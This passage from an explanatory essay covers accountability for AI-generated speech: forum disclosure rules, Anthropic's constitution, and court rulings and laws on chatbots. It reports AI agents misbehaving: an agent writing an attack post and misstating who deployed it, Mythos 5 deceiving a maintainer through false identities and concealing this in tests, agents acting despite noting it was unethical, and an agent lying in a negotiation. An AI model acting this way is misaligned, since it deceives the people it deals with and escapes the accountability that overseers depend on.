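In a comment about who was responsible, which Shambaugh quotes, the agent argued that a boss can correct or dismiss an employee, while an operator can do little more than add a note to an agent's instructions. The operator then shut the agent down, which showed that this was wrong. The same comment implied that the agent had deployed itself, and Shambaugh advised against putting much weight on the comment. Still, it shows how easily a system can produce a fluent argument about responsibility while misstating who deployed it.

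A human also did wrong in the affair. A reporter at the news site Ars Technica used AI in writing about the attack and published quotations that Shambaugh had never said. The reporter apologised and took responsibility, and the site retracted the article. Shambaugh wanted a fuller explanation but thought the system had worked, because readers knew whom to blame and could make the site earn back their trust. In MJ Rathbun's case, there was nobody readers could hold responsible in this way, which is the difficulty behind the argument that a speaker must be open to sanctions.

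### A maintainer under pressure from false names

In tests by the United Kingdom's AI Security Institute in July 2026, Mythos 5 used false identities on a maintainer, which left even less chance of a straight answer. A maintainer who asks an invented person why a change is needed has already mistaken the name for someone with a job, a reputation and ordinary reasons for wanting the code accepted, and the deception depends on that mistake.

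The evidence of a motive is nevertheless better here than in the matplotlib case. A single angry post could come from imitating the style of thousands of others. Mythos 5 combined several steps that make sense together only if they were meant to get the code approved, and it disguised them when somebody challenged it. The observers could see this because they could follow what the model did under all its names. The maintainer might have thought each false person had a good reason of their own.

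### Who answers for a paragraph

A reader can also be mistaken about who is speaking when a real person publishes a machine's words under his own name. TsviBT (2025), in *LLM-generated text is not testimony*, argues that people should not do this. According to TsviBT, how a text came about matters even if another text has the same words, because readers care mainly about the thinking behind the words. That thinking affects how readers should interpret the text and what they can do next. They may want to ask what the writer means, which alternatives he rejected and how sure he is. A person who asserts something also stakes some of his reputation on it, and others remember whether he was right.

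This matters most when claims pass through several people. In one of TsviBT's examples, David wants to shun Alice because Carol says she is a liar and Bob says she is a cheat. If Carol and Bob both got this from Eve, David has one witness, not two, and he can find this out only by asking them how they know. A language model's paragraph can't be traced to a source in this way, because it may combine what many people have said without any of them vouching for the result. TsviBT holds that, as of 2025, no thinking of the relevant kind produces such text. He adds that even if language models had minds, their text would still not be the testimony of the person who posts it.

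In March 2026 the online forum LessWrong adopted a rule that draws on this argument. Authors must put text that a model wrote or substantially revised into a marked block that names the model. They may use a model for research or light editing without a label. The moderator who announced the rule relied only on the weaker claim that somebody or something other than the author produced the words. If a reader asked why the author was so confident of some sentence, the author might have to admit that he didn't write it and, on rereading, isn't confident of it. That would be just as bad if a human assistant had written the sentence, so the rule does not depend on whether language models think.

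Several authors objected. One dictates his posts, has a model tidy them up and then edits the result. He did not want to label work he had checked carefully, and proposed that authors declare that they stand by the content as if they had written it. A moderator replied that this was roughly the right standard, but that people, even experienced authors, were surprisingly bad at judging whether they met it. This is plausible given Johansson's experiment, in which people defended a choice of photograph they had never made. An author who finds a model's smooth sentence in his own draft may come to believe that it says what he meant. Someone else pointed out that purely human writing often fails the standard too, and was told that the problem is much worse with language models.

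Another moderator thought that an author who publishes something vouches that each statement is worth the reader's time, whether or not it is the author's own opinion. He did not think false statements such as "I was surprised" were the main problem. A more unusual suggestion was to let AI agents with lasting memories publish under their own names and earn a reputation. They could then endorse or disown text that their underlying model had helped to write. Readers could question such an agent and keep a record of it, but the agent would be endorsing the text after it was written and might not know why the model had written it.

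The EA Forum (2026), where members of the effective altruism movement discuss how to do the most good, chose a milder rule. At first it asked authors to disclose heavy use of AI. Some disclosed uses they did not need to, while others posted low-effort text and claimed to have edited and endorsed it. Since July 2026 the site has run every post through an AI detector and labelled some as partly, mostly or almost entirely AI-written. Readers decide what to read, although moderators move poor posts off the front page.

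One critic there said that he cared only whether the ideas were good, and that busy senior researchers have long let junior colleagues write up their thoughts. A supporter of labels answered that readers can judge an argument for themselves but cannot see whose words they are reading, and that he wanted to know he was talking to the person named. Ghostwriting is a problem for his view, but less so for TsviBT's argument about assertion, since the senior researcher can still explain and defend the article. If what matters is who will answer for a text, a detector measures the wrong thing, because it gives the same label to an author who has tested every sentence and to one who has read none. A moderator could tell these authors apart by asking them a few questions, but could not do so for every post.

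### Giving Claude reasons in advance

Developers can also give a model reasons before anyone asks for them. In January 2026 Anthropic published a new constitution for Claude, a document it uses in training to describe the character and conduct it wants from the model. The constitution contains a few absolute prohibitions, such as one against helping to make weapons that could cause mass casualties, but it mostly explains what Anthropic wants and why, and leaves the model to judge particular cases.

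Anthropic gives two reasons for this. Rules cannot cover every situation, and training on a narrow rule may teach a model something broader that nobody intended. For example, a model trained always to recommend professional help to distressed users, even when this does them no good, might learn to put protecting itself above helping the person it is talking to.

Suppose a distressed user asks Claude why it did not just refer her to a therapist, and it replies that she needed an answer that evening. The reply may echo the constitution Anthropic trained Claude on. It could still be true, since people also learn many of their reasons from others, but it is weaker evidence of what produced the advice. Similarly, Anthropic does not treat Claude's agreement with the constitution as strong evidence that the constitution is right, because training on it shaped that agreement.

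Knowing a reason does not guarantee acting on it. Many of the agents at Hugging Face wrote that what they were doing was unethical or outside their task, but Wijk and colleagues found that this rarely held them back. To test whether training on reasons changes conduct, developers could train one copy of a model on examples of good behaviour alone and another on the same examples with the reasons added, then compare the two in situations unlike any of the examples, such as a user who already has a therapist and cannot reach her until Monday. If the second copy did better, the reasons might have guided it, or it might have benefited from more training text. A third copy, trained on the same examples with irrelevant explanations of equal length, would help to tell which.

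## How courts and legislators treat machine speakers

When a customer loses money because of a chatbot's false advice, a judge has to decide who pays, even if nobody can find out why the model gave that advice. Judges mostly use rules that legislatures and earlier courts made for people and companies. Only some of these rules depend on what somebody knew or intended.

### The airline's chatbot

When Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022, Moffatt went to Air Canada's website to book a flight from Vancouver to Toronto. According to the site's chatbot, passengers who had already travelled could claim a reduced bereavement fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue date. The chatbot's answer linked to a page where Air Canada ruled out claims after travel. Moffatt paid 1,630.36 Canadian dollars for two full-price flights and applied for a partial refund. Air Canada refused, although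 one of its representatives admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words".

In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small claims case at British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, the airline argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot, but did not explain why. Christopher Rivers, who decided the case, took this to mean, in effect, that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and he called the argument remarkable. In his view, the chatbot was just part of the website, and Air Canada was responsible for everything on it, whether it came from a chatbot or a fixed page.

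Moffatt won the claim of negligent misrepresentation. The airline owed Moffatt a duty of care and had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, and Moffatt had reasonably relied on the chatbot's answers. Rivers saw no reason why a customer should check one part of the website against another. He awarded $650.88 in damages, or $812.02 with interest and fees.

None of this required anyone to have intended to tell Moffatt anything, so Rivers did not have to decide whether the company spoke through the chatbot or merely displayed a wrong answer. Air Canada might still have been liable if the chatbot had been a person, since employers are generally liable for what their staff carelessly tell customers. The decision does not bind other courts, but its reasoning would apply to many everyday complaints about chatbots.

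### What a trading program knew

Other rules depend on a state of mind. In contract law, someone who makes a contract by mistake can sometimes escape it if the other party knew of the mistake. The Singapore Court of Appeal's *Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd* (2020) applied this rule to a contract between two computer programs.

B2C2 used a program to trade on Quoine's cryptocurrency exchange. In April 2017, after a fault in the exchange's software, Quoine's system began buying ether for some customers at whatever price it could find. B2C2's program was offering ether for about 10 bitcoin apiece, roughly 250 times the market rate, and the system accepted. Quoine reversed the trades the next day. B2C2 sued, and Quoine argued that the trades had been an obvious mistake.

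No one at either company knew about the trades when the programs made them, so the court asked what B2C2's programmer, Mr Boonen, had known. The law firm RPC explains in *Singapore Court of Appeal issues landmark decision in first cryptocurrency related trial* that such a program generally does only what its programmer set it to do, so the relevant knowledge is the programmer's. According to WongPartnership's *Singapore Court of Appeal clarifies application of unilateral mistake in algorithmic trading*, the court had to decide whether he knew that only someone making a mistake would ever accept the offer, and whether he acted to take advantage of this. The court considered his knowledge from when he wrote the program until the programs made the contract.

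The court found that he did not know this. The Asia Law Network adds that the court considered the mistake to be about how the platform worked, and that kind of mistake would not undo the contracts. Fountain Court's *Major judgment in cryptocurrency case handed down by Singapore Court of Appeal* (2020) reports that a majority of four judges held Quoine liable for reversing the trades. Jonathan Mance dissented. He would have asked what a reasonable trader would have thought on learning of the trades, and such a trader would have seen at once that something had gone badly wrong. Both the majority and Mance looked for knowledge in a person, real or hypothetical, rather than in the program.

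This approach is harder to apply to AI agents. When the reunion agent lied about a rival offer, no programmer had chosen its words, and its user did not know about the lie. *Non-Deterministic Artificial Intelligence Systems and the Future of the Law* asks whose state of mind should count when a non-deterministic system makes a contract with no human involved at the time. But determinism may be the wrong test. A language model that always takes its highest-scoring token is deterministic, yet its developers still won't know what it will say next. Looking to the programmer's knowledge made sense in *Quoine* because he had set the price himself.

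A court could instead attribute an agent's records to its user, much as courts sometimes attribute an employee's knowledge to a company. If the agent had recorded that the owner quoted the price for the wrong day, the court might treat the user as knowing this, without having to decide whether the agent had beliefs. The trial judge in *Quoine* compared the programs in the case to a kitchen blender but left open how the law should treat a computer that might have a mind of its own.

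### When a reader takes a chatbot at its word

In 2023 the journalist Frederick Riehl asked ChatGPT to summarise a lawsuit involving an American gun-rights organisation. ChatGPT falsely answered that the radio host Mark Walters had been accused of embezzling money from the organisation. Walters sued OpenAI for defamation in Georgia. Knowing Machines' *Walters v. OpenAI* describes one of OpenAI's early arguments, that ChatGPT's outputs are "probabilistic" and so can never count as statements of fact.

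That argument goes too far, because how a sentence is produced does not determine what readers take it to claim. A newspaper that chose its accusations by lottery would still be accusing people. The court ruled for OpenAI in May 2025 on a narrower ground. According to *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination*, on Eric Goldman's blog, the court held that a reasonable reader in Riehl's position could not have taken the answer as stating "actual facts" about Walters. Riehl knew that ChatGPT sometimes made things up, had seen several warnings, and was asking about a lawsuit filed after the model's training data ended. Within 90 minutes he established that the accusation was false.

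The court also found that Walters had not shown fault. A publisher is not negligent merely because it knows it can make mistakes, and Walters had no evidence of what a more careful company would have done. As a public figure, he also had to prove "actual malice", meaning that the publisher knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was true. The court looked for malice in OpenAI's conduct and found that the company had gone to great lengths to reduce such errors. It did not ask whether ChatGPT had meant to deceive Riehl. Walters also admitted that he had suffered no actual damage, so he would have lost even if the court had decided the other points differently.

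The first part of the ruling makes the legal meaning of a sentence depend on its reader, as Luhmann made communication depend on the hearer. If a general warning were always enough, a company could abuse this by advertising its chatbot as a reliable source while denying in small print that it states any facts. Tedone (2026), in *What Walters v OpenAI tells us about AI hallucinations and defamation liability*, notes that the court relied heavily on Riehl's experience with ChatGPT. She thinks that as people come to rely on chatbots at work, it will become harder to assume that users distrust them. In England, someone in Walters's position would also have to show serious harm to his reputation, which is difficult if the only reader did not believe the accusation.

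A Munich court took a stricter view of warnings in 2026. Google's AI Overviews, the summaries above its search results, had linked two publishing companies to scams, though none of the cited pages made that connection. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Large Libel Models Ruling in Germany, Allowing Liability Against Google AI* (2026) reports that the court called these claims Google's "own statements" and temporarily barred the company from repeating them. Google had argued that users could check the sources and knew not to trust AI blindly. The court answered that being able to disprove a statement does not generally free whoever made it from liability. MediaPost's *Google Challenges Court Ruling Of False AI-Generated Claims* (2026) reported in June that Google was contesting the ruling.

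Nobody at Google had written those statements or believed them. The court meant that the company was responsible for them because its system had produced something not in the search results. In the United States, a federal law, Section 230, protects websites from liability for what other people post on them. The Volokh Conspiracy argues that it would not protect a company whose own program invents an accusation.

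### The chatbot as a witness

In *Starbuck v. Google LLC* (2026), a Delaware Superior Court judge had to consider what a chatbot had said about its own conduct. The commentator Robby Starbuck alleges that Google's AI products falsely accused him of serious crimes. Google does not claim that the accusations are true. To have a case, Starbuck must show that the accusations reached someone other than himself. Part of his evidence is that Google's AI told him it had given false information about him to 2,843,917 users.

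Google objected that Starbuck could not call its AI a habitual source of falsehoods and then ask the court to believe its count of users. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Conservative Commentator Robby Starbuck's Lawsuit Alleging Google AI Had Defamed Him* (2026) quotes the judge's answer that an allegation only has to be conceivable at this early stage in Delaware. She found it conceivable that the AI tracks its users, had counted them correctly, and had admitted this without improper prompting from Starbuck. In July 2026 she let the case continue.

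The ruling does not decide whether the number is right. A chatbot can make up an exact figure as easily as a false accusation, and it usually has no access to its conversations with other people. Experiments on whether models can accurately report their own states and preferences give no reason to trust a report of this kind. Google's records would be much better evidence. The judge distinguished *Walters* because that court, after both sides had gathered evidence, had examined what the reader knew and believed. She also declined to rule on Google's warnings, since she did not yet know which users had seen them.

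### Words that nobody meant

A Florida case raised the question of intention more directly. Megan Garcia's 14-year-old son died by suicide in 2024 after long conversations with a Character.AI chatbot modelled on a *Game of Thrones* character. She sued Character Technologies, its founders and Google. The company argued that the US First Amendment, which protects freedom of speech, barred her claims.

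In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), the judge noted that the chatbot was not a person and had no constitutional rights. But she allowed the company to rely on its users' right to receive speech, so the company had to show that the chatbot's output was speech. It compared the chatbot to characters in video games, which the Supreme Court protects as speech. The judge replied that games are protected because they communicate ideas, and that the company had not explained why words put together by a language model also do.

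The judge in the Character.AI case drew on a question that Justice Amy Coney Barrett had raised in an earlier case about social media. Barrett asked whether any human being has chosen to express something when a company tells an AI to remove hateful posts and the AI decides what is hateful. The judge thought Character.AI's output was closer to that situation than to a message its makers had chosen. She was therefore "not prepared to hold" that the output was speech at that stage of the case, but she did not rule that it wasn't.

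FIRE, a free-speech organisation, argued in a brief that the ruling broke with a long tradition of applying the First Amendment to new technology. Its position has some force because the right at issue belongs to readers. A reader may have good reason to want a chatbot's account of a banned book, whether or not anyone meant it. On Grice's analysis, the chatbot may have told her nothing, but a government that blocked its answer would still have kept her from ideas she wanted to consider. Even so, not every claim about a chatbot's design is an attack on speech.

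The judge allowed Garcia's product-defect claims to proceed only insofar as they concerned the app's design and not the ideas in it. Garcia complained, for example, that the app did not check users' ages and that its characters had human mannerisms. She alleged that this design had led her son to read too much meaning into the characters' words, although the characters could not be accountable for what they said. On this view, an app is defective if its characters misleadingly appear to be responsible speakers.

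The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no higher court decided whether the output was speech. Other Florida cases also target the companies and the people who run them. Rinkerman (2026) describes a criminal investigation of OpenAI by the state's attorney general, who has also sued the company and its chief executive, Sam Altman.

### Who must give reasons

Some laws give people a right to ask why an automated system treated them as it did. The EU's data protection law entitles anyone subject to an important automated decision to "meaningful information about the logic involved". The EU Court of Justice explained what this phrase means in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22) in February 2025. The case arose after a mobile phone company refused a customer a ten-euro-a-month contract because an automated check by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet had found the customer's credit too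 poor.

The court held that the customer was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles that the agency had actually applied, including which personal data it had used and how. Neither a complicated formula nor a description of every step was enough, because an ordinary person could not follow them. It might be enough to say how different data would have changed the result. An agency that wants to keep part of its method secret must show the disputed information to a regulator or court, which then weighs the agency's interests against the customer's.

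Suppose the woman with the car loan applies to another lender for a cheaper one. The lender's program gives every applicant 40 points, adds 2 for each year at their present address and subtracts 15 for each missed payment. It approves anyone with at least 50 points. She has missed no payments and has lived at her address for three years, so she scores 40 + 2 × 3 = 46 and the program refuses her. The lender can truthfully tell her that she would have got the loan with two more years at the address.

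This account is faithful, since it describes what produced the result, but it is not yet a justification because it gives no reason why moving house should count against anyone. The lender might add that people who move often are more likely to miss payments. That is some reason to refuse her, and she can dispute it, for instance by explaining that she moved only to look after her mother. She could not do this without knowing that her address mattered. EU law also entitles her to human involvement, to give her point of view and to contest an automated decision of this kind, so somebody at the lender must be able to consider her reply.

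Article 86 of the EU's AI Act gives people a right to an explanation from the deployer, the person or organisation that uses an AI system. It applies to decisions based on the system's output in most of the high-risk uses listed in an annex to the Act, such as hiring and credit scoring. If a decision has legal effects on someone or affects them to a similar degree, and they believe it has harmed their health, safety or fundamental rights, they can ask the deployer what part the AI played and what the main elements of the decision were.

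The Act originally applied this right from 2 August 2026. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026) reports that an amending law has moved the duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the annex, and to 2 August 2028 for some other systems. Article 86 is in a different chapter from most of those duties, so lawyers may disagree about whether it already applies. But it depends on the Act's classification of systems as high-risk, so December 2027 is the safer date for anyone planning to rely on it.

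Under both laws, the duty to explain falls on a person or organisation, even if a machine writes the explanation. A lender might ask a chatbot to draft a letter explaining why the lender's program refused a loan. Even a clear and plausible letter could fail the standard in C-203/22 if it did not describe what the program had actually done.

Courts can require that the reason people give for a decision be one they acted on, even if it would have been a good reason. In *Department of Commerce v. New York* (2019), the United States Supreme Court accepted that the government could in principle ask about citizenship in the census. But it rejected the government's stated reason, which was to help enforce voting rights, because the evidence showed that officials had contrived it after deciding to ask.

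### Telling people that it is a machine

Legislators can also require companies to tell people when they are dealing with a machine. Under Article 50 of the AI Act, most of which has applied since August 2026, providers must design systems that interact directly with people to inform them that they are interacting with AI, unless this would be obvious to a reasonably well-informed and observant person. A provider of the reunion agent would therefore have to make sure that the hall's owner knew he was haggling with a machine.

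The Article also requires anyone who uses AI to write published text that informs the public on matters of public interest to disclose this, unless a human has reviewed the text and a person or company takes editorial responsibility for it. This standard is close to the one some LessWrong authors wanted, since it requires no label when someone takes responsibility for the words, even if a machine chose them.

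China has separate rules for services that imitate human companionship. Before the rules took effect on 15 July 2026, ByteDance and Alibaba planned to disable their humanlike custom agents (South China Morning Post, *ByteDance and Alibaba to disable humanlike AI custom agents as new rules loom*, July 2026). The government's December 2025 draft required providers to tell users they were talking to AI, to remind them of this if they seemed to be growing too dependent, and to suggest a break after two hours of continuous use.

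The repeated reminders suggest that the drafters did not expect one notice to be enough. A disclosure corrects a false belief about who is writing, but it may not change how a lonely user feels at the end of a long conversation.

### Laws against legal personhood

Several American states have ruled out legal personhood for AI, including Idaho in 2022, North Dakota in 2023 and Utah in 2024. Idaho's law also denies personhood to animals, inanimate objects and parts of the natural environment. It excludes dogs, which can want things and feel pain, along with lakes, which can't, so its exclusion of AI systems is no evidence that they lack minds.

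House Bill 469, introduced in Ohio in 2025, would declare AI systems nonsentient. If it became law, Ohio judges would have to treat the systems as nonsentient, but the law could not establish whether they actually are. The bill would also bar AI systems from owning property or running companies, and would make humans or organisations responsible for harm the systems cause. Legislators could adopt these rules without the declaration, since they have practical reasons to ensure that someone can be held responsible.

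Legislatures have long granted legal personhood without requiring a mind. A company can own property, make contracts and appear in court from the day it is registered, even if it has no employees and has never decided anything. Registration does not depend on whether the company has a mind of its own, as List and Pettit think some organisations do. In 2017 the European Parliament asked the European Commission to consider a status of "electronic person" for the most advanced robots, so that they could be liable for damage they caused. The proposal was about compensation and did not depend on whether robots had intentions. The Commission did not take it up.

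A legislature could still give AI agents a limited legal personality, perhaps with a compulsory fund to pay for any harm they caused. Without such a fund, this status would mainly protect the agents' owners. If Air Canada's chatbot had been a legal person with no money and sole responsibility for its statements, Moffatt could have won the case and received nothing.
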